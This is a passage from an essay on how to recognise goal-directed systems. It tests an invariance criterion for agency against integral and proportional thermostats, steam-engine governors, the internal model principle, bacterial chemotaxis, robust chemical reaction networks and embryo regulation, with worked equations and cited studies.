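| Alteration (from $k=1$, $T_{out}=0$, $r=20$) | Proportional control | Integral control |
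|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 20 |
| 10 degrees outdoors | 18.0 | 20 |
| Walls twice as leaky | 13.3 | 20 |
| Heater at half strength | 13.3 | 20 |
| Controller responds twice as strongly | 17.8 | 20 |
| Sensor reads 2 degrees too high | 14.4 | 18 |
| Dial turned to 22 | 17.6 | 22 |

The integral controller also passes the locking test, and its equations are the same as the boat's, with the heater in place of the rudder. If someone fixes the heating at 20 and the outdoor temperature falls to −10, the room drops to 10. If the controller can adjust the heating, it raises it to 30 and the room returns to 20.

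### Where the controller fails

Real heaters have a maximum output. If this one can deliver at most 30, the room stays at 20 only while $k(20 - T_{out})$ is 30 or less. With $k = 1$ that holds for outdoor temperatures down to −10, and with the leakier walls only down to 5. Below that the heater is saturated. It runs at full power, and the room's temperature falls degree for degree with the outdoor temperature, as if there were no controller. The heater can't cool the room either, so when it is 25 degrees outdoors the room goes to 25.

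Saturation can also cause overheating later. Suppose it is −15 outdoors for a day, so the room stays at about 15. Because the error persists, the setting $u$ keeps climbing long after the heater has reached its maximum. When the weather returns to 0, the heater keeps running at full power, warming the room well past 20, until the room has been too hot for long enough to bring the setting back down. Engineers call this windup and design controllers to avoid it.

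The other limit is stability. The two equations above always settle, though they may overshoot first. A real radiator takes time to warm up, and the delay can set the room swinging. If the heat follows the setting with a lag of $\tau$, the room settles only when

$$K < \frac{k}{\tau} + \frac{k^2}{C}.$$

With $C = 10$, $\tau = 1$ and $k = 1$, the limit on $K$ is 1.1, and a controller with $K = 0.8$ works well. If the owner insulates the house and halves $k$, the limit falls to 0.525, and the same controller makes the room temperature swing more and more widely around 20 until the heater's maximum and minimum output cap the swings. A heater twice as powerful also causes growing swings, because it doubles the effective $K$. In both cases 20 is still the only equilibrium temperature, but it is no longer an attractor.

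If someone wires the heating controller to a cooler, it responds to a cold room by cooling it further. The controller has no way to detect that its output now lowers the temperature. Kosoy's requirement that an agent learn which world it is in would therefore exclude the controller.

### The sensor and the dial

Suppose the sensor reads $s$ degrees too high. The heating now stops changing when $T + s = r$, so the room settles at $r - s$. With $s = 2$ it settles at 18, and it holds 18 through changes of weather, walls and heater as firmly as it held 20. A lamp under the thermostat can have the same effect, because it warms the sensor without warming the room much. So a change in the environment can move the target in the same way as a change in the mechanism.

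Damage to the integrator, the part that accumulates the error, also moves the target. If the setting leaks at a rate of $0.1u$ while the error builds it up with $K = 0.5$, the room settles at 16.7 in freezing weather, because the leak has turned the device into a proportional controller with a multiplier of 5.

The integral thermostat therefore keeps its target under most alterations and loses it under a few. Flint calls a system retargetable if a very small change can give it a new target while leaving it just as robust. A thermostat is retargetable because it has a dial, but a ball in a valley isn't, because one would have to move the valley to change where the ball settles.

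One commenter on Flint's proposal pointed out that interfering with a thermostat's dial or temperature sensor changes the final temperature, but fitting a more powerful heating element does not. The commenter wondered whether an agent's goal lies at the last point in the chain of causes where interference still changes the target. This rule works fairly well for the integral controller, where that point is the integrator. For the proportional controller, the rule puts the goal in the heater or even the walls, since changing those also changes the final temperature. The chain is also a loop, because the room affects the sensor, so which point is last depends on where one starts.

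An outcome that changes when a few specific things are altered, but not when anything else is, may be a better mark of a goal than one that merely resists change. This test excludes the bolted rock, whose position people can change only by moving it. It also helps locate the target within the device, which invariance alone does not.

But the marble in gimbals has this profile too. If someone glues a coin to one side of the bowl's rim, the bowl hangs at a slight angle and the marble settles a little off centre. This small change in one place gives the marble a new target, which it holds as well as it held the old one, however the deck tilts.

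The profile also excludes some things it should include. Flint notes that changing the shape of a tree's leaves would mean altering the genes in all its cells. Nobody knows of a small, local change that would reliably give a person a new aim. Something that protected its goals from tampering would be even harder to retarget but hardly less of an agent, because retargetability mostly measures how easily someone else can steer a thing.

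The profile also does not distinguish a goal from a mistake. A thermostat set to 18 degrees with a good sensor and one set to 20 with a sensor that reads 2 degrees high keep a room at the same temperature in any weather. Bedau worried that a faulty regulator would count as aiming at whatever wrong value its fault leads it to, which for the second thermostat is 18.

One could reply that the thermostat's real target is a sensor reading of 20. This is a fair description, since a heater at full power can still miss that target, and when the lamp warms the sensor, the device holds the reading and lets the room get cold. The experiment with plankton and artificial lamps is of the same sort. A person in the cold room would begin to doubt the thermometer, but the thermostat has nothing to check its sensor against.

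### Governors and moderators

A steam engine slows down when its load increases and speeds up when the load comes off. In the governor associated with James Watt, two heavy balls on hinged arms spin with the engine. When the engine runs faster, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. In a passage that Bedau quotes, Nagel used this as an example of a goal-directed system and took its goal to be "a certain rotation speed of the engine's driving wheel".

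The engine doesn't hold that speed. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell, in *On Governors* (1868), described Watt's device as one of several in which more driving power produces more speed, though much less than it would without the device. Following the engineer C. W. Siemens, he preferred to call regulators of this sort moderators. If $V$ is the normal speed, $P$ the driving force, $R$ the resistance and $F$ the strength of the correction, the engine settles at

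$$v = V + \frac{P - R}{F}.$$

With $V = 100$ and $F = 10$, an engine whose driving force exceeds the resistance by 20 runs at 102. If a heavier load then makes the resistance exceed the driving force by 30, the engine runs at 97. This is proportional control, and the speed drops as the room's temperature did.

A true governor uses integral control. The correction acts on a separate moving piece, which keeps increasing the resistance while the engine is too fast and reverses when it is too slow. The engine then returns to the same speed whatever the driving power or load, "within the working limits of the machine", beyond which the control saturates.

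In the ideal version, with no friction on the moving piece, Maxwell found something stronger. When that piece comes to rest, the engine has also made up every turn that it lost or gained during the disturbance, so a clock driven by the engine would show the right time. But this version never settles. If $M$ and $B$ are the inertias of the engine and the moving piece, $G$ the braking that the piece applies for each unit it moves, and $Y$ the viscous drag on it, the condition for stability is

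$$\left(\frac{F}{M} + \frac{Y}{B}\right)\frac{Y}{B} > \frac{G}{B},$$

and without drag the left side is zero. Maxwell's remedy was to hang a weight from the piece in a thick liquid. The engine then settles at exactly the normal speed, but the clock stays fast or slow by a fixed amount.

Maxwell also described a governor by Fleeming Jenkin. Adjusting it to respond faster and faster eventually caused a "dancing motion" and made the main shaft jerk. The governor's normal speed depended partly on the friction between two surfaces, which Maxwell counted as a disadvantage because nobody could keep the surfaces in the same condition. Wear would slowly change that speed even if nobody adjusted the governor.

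Nagel's example of a goal-directed system therefore fails the invariance criterion if the target is an exact speed, while less famous governors pass. Nagel may not have minded. His mark of persistence, as Bedau states it, requires restoring forces that eventually balance the deflecting ones. The forces balance at a speed of 97 and the heat flows balance at 16 degrees, as they do wherever a system settles, so persistence in this sense doesn't show whether the system has settled on its target.

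### What a system that passes must contain

Francis and Wonham (1975) proved, in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, that a linear regulator must contain something like the integrator if it is to stay stable and keep its exact target when its parameters change slightly in specified ways. Such a regulator must feed back the variable it regulates, and its feedback loop must contain a model of the process that generates the disturbances and the signals it has to follow. Francis and Wonham returned to the subject in *The internal model principle of control theory* (1976).

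A controller's internal model can be very simple. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, gives the integrator as a familiar example. Constant weather obeys $dT_{out}/dt = 0$, and the integrator obeys $du/dt = 0$ when the error is zero. The integrator is a model of constant weather because it follows the same rule, so it can keep supplying a constant amount of heat when there is no error. A proportional controller can't do this, which is why its room stays at 16.

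The controller needs a different model for other kinds of weather. If the outdoor temperature falls by one degree an hour, the integral controller with $K = 0.5$ and $k = 1$ leaves the room at 18 until the heater saturates, because the heating must keep rising and only an error makes it rise. A second integrator removes this error, with some proportional control to keep the room stable. To cancel the daily temperature cycle exactly, the controller needs an oscillator with a period of 24 hours, which raises and lowers the heating in step with the weather, but it would no longer cancel the cycle exactly if days became longer.

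What the system must contain therefore depends on the range of changes the tester chooses. Wonham's general proof assumes changes varied enough to take both the outside world and the plant (the thing under control) through all their states. A similar condition could justify widening the test on the marble in gimbals. Tilting the deck is a narrow range of changes, and the tester could add steady sideways pulls, which the gimbals don't cancel. But the range can't include every change to the regulator's own parts, as the leaking integrator shows.

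A controller can satisfy the principle without distinguishing between the causes of heat loss. The heating might settle at 20 because it is freezing outdoors and the walls are sound, or because it is 10 degrees outdoors and the walls are twice as leaky. The integrator records only how much heat the room needs. *The Internal Model Principle*, an explanatory post on the Alignment Forum, treats one of the theorem's conditions as a rule about labelling. If two states of the environment never lead to different behaviour by the controller, one treats them as the same state before applying the theorem.

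Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, treat the model as a map from the states of the whole system to the states of the controller, under which the two evolve in step. A designer or theorist uses this map to describe the system from outside, and it need not correspond to any mechanism in the controller.

In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani argues that things with no real model can meet the definition. One example is a bicycle's suspension spring on bumpy ground. Each ground height gives the spring a different length, so changes in the spring mirror changes in the ground. But nothing uses the spring to predict the ground, and it carries information only while the ground is pushing on it.

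One could add a requirement that the environment stop affecting the controller once the system is on target. Thobani responds with the example of a rock on a beach where the waves alternate between high and low. The first wave either throws the rock up the beach or drags it to the seabed, and radioactive emissions inside the rock serve as a clock. The rock's position and the clock together determine the height of every later wave, so one can group the rock's states to match the waves exactly. He concludes that a real model has to make predictions that an agent can use, and the theorem doesn't require this.

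The theorem doesn't apply to the simplest household thermostats, which switch a heater on when the room falls to, say, 19.5 and off when it reaches 20.5. With a heater that gives 30 when on, and $k = 1$, this keeps the room within half a degree of 20 for any outdoor temperature between −9.5 and 20.5, without an integrator. Baltieri and colleagues point out that the principle assumes a controller that runs by itself once the system is on target, which is false of a controller that has to keep reacting to noise to stay within a margin. The switching thermostat also has to keep reacting. If the target is a range rather than a single value, a system can meet the invariance criterion without containing an internal model, even in the theorem's thin sense.

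### Is a thermostat an agent?

The case for calling such devices purposeful goes back at least to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow. They wanted a respectable scientific use for the word "teleological" and applied it to purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, where the remaining distance from the goal guides what the thing does next. They counted some machines as purposeful. They also compared patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass to their lips, with a machine whose feedback lacks damping, a fault that Jenkin's governor and the insulated house share.

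On this view a thermostat is a very minimal agent. It has a sensor, an effect on the world and a stored value that it compares with the sensor's reading, which is the sort of inner state Okasha wanted. Agency would then come in degrees, and a person would differ from a thermostat in the number of targets and the range of obstacles each could get past. Bedau agrees that a regulated steam engine is goal-directed, but because its steady speed benefits its users.

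Others would say the thermostat shows that the criterion is too weak. *Selection vs Control* quotes a definition under which an optimizer must search through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A thermostat represents its objective but never searches. The definition may be too strict, since it also excludes plants, which *Selection vs Control* describes as much more powerful than inanimate things like bottle caps. The piece also raises the question of when a powerful control process becomes an agent.

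A thermostat can also only do more or less of one thing. Romeo climbs the wall when he can't walk through it, but a thermostat won't shut a window when its heater breaks. This difference is real, but a designer can easily blur it by connecting two heaters to the same integral controller. If one is destroyed, the other takes over the whole load. That looks like finding another route, but in the equations, losing one of the two heaters is the same as having a single heater drop to half strength.

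The criterion's biggest problem is where it draws the line. The proportional and integral thermostats have the same sensor, dial and heater, and differ only in that the integral one accumulates the error. Few people would call only one of them an agent. Yet if the target is exactly 20 degrees, the criterion accepts the integral thermostat and rejects the proportional one. If the target is anything from 19 to 21 degrees, the proportional thermostat with a multiplier of 99 also passes, in any weather down to −80 if the heater is big enough, and so does a marble in a steep enough bowl.

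## Bacteria and chemical reactions that hold a fixed level

Living cells contain integral controllers that nobody designed. The best understood is in *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium that swims towards food. It swims fairly straight for about a second, tumbles for about a tenth of a second, and sets off in a random new direction. According to Biocircuits' *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*, the cell is too small to compare the amount of a chemical at two points along its body, so it compares amounts over time as it swims. The cell tumbles less often when the amount of an attractant (a chemical it swims towards) is rising, so it goes further in that direction. Biologists call this chemotaxis.

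If someone adds attractant evenly to the whole dish, the bacteria tumble less for a while, even though no direction is better than another. Over the next few minutes they return to their former tumbling rate, although the attractant is still there. This return, called adaptation, works over about five orders of magnitude of attractant concentration. A cell that didn't adapt would keep tumbling rarely in a rich medium and couldn't respond to a further increase.

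### How the tumbling rate comes back

The receptors that detect attractant switch between an active and an inactive form. An enzyme attached to an active receptor passes phosphate to a protein called CheY, which binds to the cell's motors and causes tumbling. Attractant makes receptors less likely to be active, while small chemical tags called methyl groups make them more likely to be. The enzyme CheR attaches these tags and the enzyme CheB removes them. When attractant arrives, activity drops at once, and then methylation slowly rises until activity has recovered.

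For the return to be exact, methylation has to change by just the right amount at every concentration. Earlier models achieved this by assuming finely tuned rates. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed a mechanism that needs no tuning. In its simplest version CheR always works at full speed $V_R$, while CheB acts only on active receptors. If $M$ is the number of methylated receptors and $y$ the number of active ones, then

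$$\frac{dM}{dt} = V_R - V_B\,\frac{y}{K_b + y},$$

where $V_B$ is CheB's top speed and $K_b$ is the number of active receptors at which it reaches half that speed. Methylation stops changing only at

$$y^* = K_b\,\frac{V_R}{V_B - V_R},$$

a formula that doesn't contain the attractant.

If $V_R = 1$, $V_B = 3$ and $K_b = 10$, then $y^* = 5$. Suppose that 10 receptors are methylated and half of those are active. Attractant then cuts the active share to a quarter, and $y$ falls to 2.5. CheB now removes 0.6 methyl groups per unit of time while CheR still adds 1, so methylation rises until 20 receptors are methylated. A quarter of 20 is 5, so activity is back at its original level. If methylation were locked at 10, activity would stay at 2.5, so the cell passes the locking test. Its capacity to compensate is limited by the number of receptors. With only 30 in total, it can't restore $y$ to 5 if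 the attractant leaves fewer than one in six methylated receptors active.

### Changing the amounts of the proteins

Barkai and Leibler simulated a fuller model in which each receptor has several methylation sites. Their reference cell had 10,000 receptor complexes, 2,000 molecules of CheB and 200 of CheR. They randomly altered its rate constants and protein amounts to make 6,157 variants, and gave each a large dose of attractant. When they changed every parameter by a factor of two, over 80 per cent of the variants still returned to within 15 per cent of their activity before the dose. Adaptation time and the level of activity to which the cells returned both varied a great deal between variants.

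The simple formula gives the same pattern. If $V_R$ rises from 1 to 1.5, activity still returns exactly to a fixed level after each dose of attractant, but that level moves from 5 to 10.

Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999), in *Robustness in bacterial chemotaxis*, tested this on real bacteria. They engineered cells in which an added chemical controlled how much CheR the cell made, and filmed them before and after a saturating dose of attractant. These are some of the values that Biocircuits read off their graphs:

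| CheR, relative to normal | Precision (1 = exact return) | Tumbles per second | Minutes to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.13 | 0.19 | 22 |
| 1.2 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 9 |
| 2.2 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 5 |
| 5.7 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 1 |

Precision stayed between 0.82 and 1.16 at every nonzero amount of CheR for which Biocircuits gives a value, while the tumbling rate more than tripled and the adaptation time fell about twentyfold. Cells with no CheR didn't tumble. Biocircuits describes CheR as varying about a hundredfold, but the amounts it plots differ only about fifteenfold.

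Biologists call this adaptation robust, but it is not quite the robustness that the invariance criterion requires. The tumbling rate to which the cell returns depends on its amount of CheR. If the target is a tumbling rate, the bacterium keeps it when the surroundings change but loses it when someone changes the amount of this one protein. CheR works like the dial on a thermostat, and Barkai and Leibler suggested that a cell might shift its activity over long periods by making more or less of the enzyme.

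However, $y^*$ depends only on $K_b$ and on the ratio of $V_R$ to $V_B$, so doubling both speeds leaves it at 5. *Dependence of Bacterial Chemotaxis on Gradient Shape and Adaptation Rate* notes that the genes for CheR and CheB sit next to each other and that the cell transcribes them together, so their ratio probably stays about the same when their amounts fluctuate. This protects the set point against the most likely change in the cell's parts, but a test that alters only CheR shifts it directly. Another bacterium, *Bacillus subtilis*, has two additional feedback loops, and the model in *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis* predicts that its resting level hardly depends on the amount of either enzyme.

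The return is also less exact in real cells than in the equations. *Phenotypic diversity and temporal variability in a bacterial signaling network*, which measured cells one at a time, found that activity recovered on average to 79 per cent of its earlier level, with large differences between cells. *Precision and kinetics of adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis*, by Meir, Jakovljevic and colleagues, found measurable losses of precision at attractant concentrations as low as 10 micromolar in cells with a single type of receptor. *Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis* found that adaptation became less precise when any one of four methylation sites was replaced with an amino acid that can't carry a methyl group, and less precise still when several were replaced. Requiring an exact return would therefore rule out many real bacteria, as it rules out the proportional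 thermostat.

### Methylation as an integrator

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, showed that Barkai and Leibler's model has integral control built into its structure. In the simple version this takes one line of algebra:

$$\frac{dM}{dt} = \frac{V_B - V_R}{K_b + y}\,(y^* - y).$$

This is the thermostat's second equation, with methylation in place of the heater setting. The multiplier varies with $y$ but stays positive as long as CheB's top speed exceeds CheR's. Methylation is therefore a running total of past error. Yi and colleagues also argued that any system that adapts exactly without fine tuning must use some form of integral control.

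Okasha wants an inner representation of the endpoint, which a thermostat has and the bacterium lacks. Barkai and Leibler describe activity as "continuously compared" to a reference value, but that value is the activity at which two enzymes work equally fast, and no molecule in the cell stores it.

### A level of activity, not a place

The bacterium holds its receptor activity constant, and therefore its tumbling rate, but not its position. After adapting, a cell in a rich patch tumbles as often as a cell in a poor one.

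The cell also does not keep this level while it climbs towards food. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014), in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, point out that activity returns to its resting state only if the input stays constant. A cell swimming up a gradient meets more and more attractant, so its methylation has to keep rising, and methylation rises only while activity is below $y^*$. With the numbers above, a steady rise of 0.4 per unit of time requires an activity of 2.5. A steadily falling outdoor temperature leaves a thermostat's room too cold for the same reason. This error helps the bacterium, because lower activity means fewer tumbles, so the cell travels further up the gradient. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* suggests viewing exact adaptation as a consequence of sensing change over time.

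To test whether a bacterium's real target is food, an experiment should alter the cell and see whether it still reaches food. *Dependence of Bacterial Chemotaxis on Gradient Shape and Adaptation Rate* reports a similar test. In soft agar, cells spread towards food equally well at any amount of CheR and CheB above a threshold, although these amounts set the speed of adaptation. Cells below the threshold did badly, and in simulations they ran without tumbling and spent most of their time trapped. So tumbling seems to get a normal cell out of dead ends, much as random searching gets James's frog out from under the jar. These results are better evidence that a bacterium is an agent than the constancy of its tumbling rate is.

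### Two reactions that hold a level

A mixture of two chemicals can also hold a level. Guy Shinar and Martin Feinberg, in *Structural Sources of Robustness in Biochemical Reaction Networks* (2010), identified a large class of reaction networks in which one substance settles at the same concentration however much material is present. They called this absolute concentration robustness. A small example has two substances and two reactions:

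$$A + B \xrightarrow{k_1} 2B, \qquad B \xrightarrow{k_2} A.$$

When a molecule of B meets a molecule of A, it converts it into another B. Each B also turns back into A at random. If reaction rates are proportional to the concentrations of the ingredients, then

$$\frac{dB}{dt} = k_1AB - k_2B = B\,(k_1A - k_2), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = -\frac{dB}{dt}.$$

The mixture can settle with some B in it only when $A = k_2/k_1$. Both reactions use one B, so the amount of B cancels. With $k_1 = 0.1$ and $k_2 = 0.5$, A settles at 5. A total of 8 ends as 5 of A and 3 of B, a total of 20 as 5 and 15, and a total of 100 as 5 and 95. In the more ordinary reaction, where A and B simply turn into each other at equal rates, A would settle at 4, 10 and 50 for the same totals. *ReactionKinetics* (2011) describes the same contrast.

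This works only if B doesn't die out, which requires a total above $k_2/k_1$ and some B at the start. With a total of 4, A can never reach 5, so B disappears and A ends at 4. Even with a larger total, if there are few enough molecules, they might all turn into A by chance, and neither reaction can then make more B.

The level also changes when a rate constant changes. Doubling $k_2$ raises it to 10, and doubling $k_1$ lowers it to 2.5. The formal definition in *Bifunctional enzyme provides absolute concentration robustness in multisite covalent modification networks* (2023) applies to a fixed set of rate constants and requires A to have the same value in every steady state where all the substances are present.

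The same equations are a simple model of an infection that leaves no immunity. A stands for healthy people and B for infected people, who infect others and later recover. The number of healthy people settles at $k_2/k_1$ whatever the size of the population, yet nobody thinks the infection aims for that number. Kosoy complained that a loose definition of optimization would group pandemics with AI. In this model, a pandemic holds a fixed level, as does one of the best-studied control systems in biology.

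Pouring more A into the flask changes only the mixture's state, and a pendulum can also withstand a change of state. But the mixture tolerates some changes to its rules too. Suppose someone adds a third substance that reversibly stores A, so that the stored amount always ends up equal to the free amount. With a total of 20, the mixture settles at 5 free A, 5 stored A and 10 B. Free A returns to its old level because some of the B turns into A.

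Cappelletti, Gupta and Khammash (2019) proved that the class of networks Shinar and Feinberg studied contains a hidden integral structure, which makes them more robust than anyone had realised. In the two-reaction example, dividing the equation for B by B gives

$$\frac{d(\ln B)}{dt} = k_1\left(A - \frac{k_2}{k_1}\right).$$

The logarithm of B therefore adds up the past error in A, just as methylation adds up the past error in activity. The mixture even passes the locking test. Suppose a tube adds 1.5 units of A per unit of time to the mixture with a total of 20. If someone keeps B at 15 by removing the surplus, A settles at 6. If B can grow, A drifts back towards 5, and it is at about 5.1 by the time B has reached 150. (If the tube removes A instead, B runs out and the level is lost.)

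### What separates the bacterium from the flask

*E. coli* adapts over five orders of magnitude of attractant concentration, and the equations for the flask allow any total above 5, so the range of changes each withstands doesn't distinguish them. Both hold their level when the amounts of certain outside substances change, and in both the level shifts when the balance between two opposing rates changes.

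A stored record of past error doesn't separate them either, since both have one. Neither stores its set point.

The flask also meets Heylighen's requirement that a goal be far from equilibrium. *Sensitivity and Robustness in Chemical Reaction Networks* (Shinar, Alon and Feinberg, 2009) derives lower limits on how strongly concentrations must respond to changes in total supply. The limits apply to a wide class of networks, including every network in which each reaction balances its own reverse, as at thermodynamic equilibrium. The two-reaction mixture isn't in that class. When its total is 20, it converts 7.5 units of A into B per unit of time and the same amount back by a different reaction. Real chemicals could do that only with a constant supply of energy.

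The remaining difference is that the bacterium's search for food depends on its activity level, while nothing in the flask depends on A being at 5. According to *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, the motors respond only within a narrow range of phosphorylated CheY, so a cell whose activity settled far outside that range could not steer. Its search for food would then fail whether or not we were interested in bacteria.

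But this is a fact about how the level serves the cell, and the level's movements alone don't show it. Bedau's marble was likewise only a marble until it became part of a creature's organ of balance. Networks like the one in the flask can also become part of an organism. In models of an *E. coli* signalling system made up of the proteins EnvZ and OmpR, the active form of OmpR settles at a concentration that doesn't depend on the total amount of either protein.

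Some biologists take adaptation as a sign of something mental. *Macromolecular networks and intelligence in microorganisms* lists robust adaptation as an important feature of microbial "intelligence", a word it puts in quotation marks. If adaptation were enough, the two-reaction mixture in the flask would show this sign too. Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021), in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, might accept a version of this, since they try to show how goal-directed systems could emerge step by step from reaction networks that maintain themselves. The mixture doesn't get far along that path, because it maintains B only as long as someone has supplied enough material. The invariance criterion is a better test of agency when applied to the whole bacterium and its search for food than when applied to the level of any chemical.

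### Building the property on purpose

Engineers can now put such controllers into living cells. Aoki, Lillacci and colleagues (2019), in *A universal biomolecular integral feedback controller for robust perfect adaptation*, used two proteins that inactivate each other by binding together. Call them $Z_1$ and $Z_2$. The cell makes $Z_1$ at a constant rate $\mu$, and $Z_1$ switches on production of the protein to be regulated, $X$. In turn, $X$ causes the cell to make $Z_2$ at a rate $\theta X$. Binding removes one molecule of each, so it has no effect on the difference between them:

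$$\frac{d(Z_1 - Z_2)}{dt} = \mu - \theta X.$$

If the system settles, $X$ settles at $\mu/\theta$. With $\mu = 10$ and $\theta = 2$, the level is 5, no matter how fast the cell breaks $X$ down. Aoki and colleagues proved that in noisy cells, any controller that guarantees a fixed level for an arbitrary network must contain this arrangement. The level held fixed is the average over many cells, or over a long time in one cell.

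The researchers built the controller in *E. coli* from a pair of *Bacillus subtilis* proteins, SigW and RsiW. One added chemical raised production of SigW, and another raised production of RsiW. To disturb the system, they switched on an enzyme that destroys the regulated protein. The level of a fluorescent marker that tracks this protein hardly changed in cells with feedback, but in most conditions it fell by more than 40 per cent in cells without it. Growing cells dilute the controller's proteins, which acts like a leak in the integrator, and adaptation to the enzyme was exact only over about a threefold range of levels. Levels also tended to vary more from cell to cell with feedback than without it.

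In another experiment, the controller regulated a gene that the cells needed to grow, because the team had deleted the cells' own copy and withheld the nutrient that would have made up for its loss. At one setting, cells with feedback kept growing at the same rate when the temperature dropped from 37 to 30 degrees, while cells without feedback slowed down a lot. Cold could well alter production of both controller proteins, but their ratio determines the set point, so Aoki and colleagues expect any disturbance that affects both similarly to cancel out, as it does for CheR and CheB.

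Other groups have built similar controllers. *In vitro implementation of robust gene regulation* describes one that works outside cells, and *A Biomolecular Circuit for Automatic Gene Regulation in Mammalian Cells* describes a gene-regulating circuit based on the gene-editing technology CRISPR. *Engineering principles in plant metabolism*, a plant biology review, applies the same ideas to natural metabolism and notes that treating a group of reactions as a controller shifts attention from the individual reactions to the structure of the network.

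The growth experiment is also an odd case for theories of goals. Bedau could say that the controller has a goal because it does what its builders want. *A Matter of Time* would base goals on self-maintenance rather than on the builders' wishes. Here the experimenters chose the growth rate by adjusting the dose of a chemical, but the cells needed the controlled gene to live, so the imposed target had also become part of how they stayed alive.

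## Embryos and worms that rebuild the same body

The cells of an embryo keep to a far more complicated target than the single quantity that a thermostat or an adapting bacterium holds steady. They often build a body of the usual form even after an injury or an abnormal start, and some adult animals can restore that form after losing a part. Experimenters have changed the number, size and position of an animal's cells, and in many cases the body came out nearly the same. In flatworms, they have also changed the form of the body that the cells rebuild.

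### Half an embryo

In 1888 the German embryologist Wilhelm Roux killed one of the first two cells of a frog embryo with a hot needle. The other cell developed into half an embryo, and Roux concluded that each cell carries the instructions for its own part of the body. Three years later Hans Driesch tried something similar with sea urchins, but he shook the two cells apart instead of leaving a dead one attached. Each cell at first divided as if its partner were still there and formed an open half-sphere. Then the half-spheres closed up, and some of them grew into small but complete swimming larvae. Separated cells from four-cell embryos could do this too. (When later experimenters removed one of the frog's two cells, the remaining cell could also form a whole embryo, so Roux's result owed something to the dead cell.)

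Driesch had changed the amount of material and the number of cells. The larvae kept their form and proportions but were smaller, made of fewer cells, each of the ordinary size. The embryo passes the locking test, since each cell would have produced half a larva if it had kept making what it makes in an intact embryo.

Driesch thought that no machine could be cut in half and leave two whole machines, so he concluded that something non-physical, which he called entelechy, guides development. Few biologists followed him. In the sea urchins he studied, a piece of the embryo regains the whole form only if it has the right contents. The top and bottom of the egg contain different materials. The first two divisions run from top to bottom, so each of the four cells gets a share of everything, but the third runs across and separates top from bottom. In the 1920s and 1930s, Sven Hörstadius cut embryos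 across in this way. The top halves became hollow balls of cells without a gut, while the bottom halves often made something close to a larva.

There is also an upper size limit. *Stentor* is a trumpet-shaped, single-celled pond creature about two millimetres long when extended. *What determines cell size?* (2012) recounts that the biologist Vance Tartar grafted several of them into large masses and never obtained a normal giant, though the same masses, cut into smaller pieces, could regenerate normal single stentors. The range of changes $P$ that such a system withstands is therefore limited, and the limits can be quite close to normal size.

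### Bigger cells, the same tubes

Driesch's larvae had too few cells of ordinary size, but some newt larvae have cells of abnormal size. A normal newt cell contains two sets of chromosomes, but eggs laid in the laboratory sometimes produce larvae whose cells have one, three or five sets, and cells with more sets are larger. Fankhauser (1945), in *Maintenance of Normal Structure in Heteroploid Salamander Larvae*, compared such larvae with normal ones. Cells with five sets were about five times as large as those with one. Yet young larvae with two, three or five sets were all about the same size, because those with larger cells had fewer of them.

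Having fewer cells isn't enough to preserve a tube whose wall is one cell thick, because larger cells of the same shape would make the wall thicker. Fankhauser cut thin slices through the tubules of the larval kidney and found that the cells had changed shape too. Cells with one set of chromosomes were nearly cubes, while those with five were very flat, and their wall was as thin as in a diploid except where the nuclei bulged. The tubules were about the same width in all the larvae.

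Describing this work in *What determines cell size?*, John Wallingford reports five or six cells around the tubule in diploids and two in animals with five sets of chromosomes. These counts fit the difference in cell size, because cells with five sets have about two and a half times the volume of diploid cells, so a wall with the same dimensions has room for about 40 per cent as many.

This is better evidence for the invariance criterion than most, because the change in mechanism affects every cell and lasts for life. It would make the animal bigger if nothing compensated, and in plants extra chromosome sets often do produce giants.

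Fankhauser also reported where the compensation fails. Larvae with a single set of chromosomes compensate only partly, and the gonads of newts with three sets don't adjust their cell number. The retina of young larvae with five sets was thinner than normal, which Fankhauser called "over-compensation" and thought might be temporary. *Ploidy and neuron size impact nervous system development and function in Xenopus* (2026) found that the brains of frogs with three sets have fewer, larger neurons and are slightly but significantly larger than normal.

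Fly wings show the same tolerance. *Growth and size control during development* (2017) reports that altering genes that control cell division changed the number of cells in the wing four- to fivefold without changing its final size. In some cases, plant seeds that have received a lethal dose of radiation can also grow into remarkably normal seedlings without any cell division, because the cells already in the embryo enlarge.

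### A ruler or a proportion

Wallingford infers from the newts that something senses the size of the cells and adjusts their shape. There is a simpler explanation, which *Recounting the history of polyploid research in D. melanogaster* (2025) takes from the biologist Lewis Wolpert. Suppose a signalling chemical, a morphogen, spreads from a source and breaks down at a steady rate. Its concentration at distance $x$ is then

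$$c(x) = c_0\,e^{-x/\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ depends on how fast the chemical spreads and how fast it breaks down. Cell size doesn't come into it. If an organ ends where the concentration has fallen to a tenth of $c_0$, it ends at $\lambda \ln 10$, which is 230 units when $\lambda = 100$, whether large or small cells fill the space. The history compares this to a football pitch, whose goalposts stay put whether the players are fat or thin. On this account, nothing has to detect that the cells are the wrong size.

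But a ruler of fixed length can't explain Driesch's larvae. In an embryo 500 units long, a boundary 230 units from the front lies 46 per cent of the way along. An embryo of the same shape with a quarter of the volume is 315 units long, so the same boundary would lie 73 per cent of the way along, and the dwarf would have too much front and too little back. Driesch's dwarfs had roughly normal proportions, so something in them must adjust to the size of the whole.

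Danny Ben-Zvi and Naama Barkai proposed a mechanism for this in 2010. A second chemical extends the morphogen's range, and the morphogen shuts off production of that second chemical. If the second chemical hardly breaks down, it goes on accumulating until the morphogen at the far end of the tissue reaches a threshold $\theta$. With a tissue of length $L$, this gives

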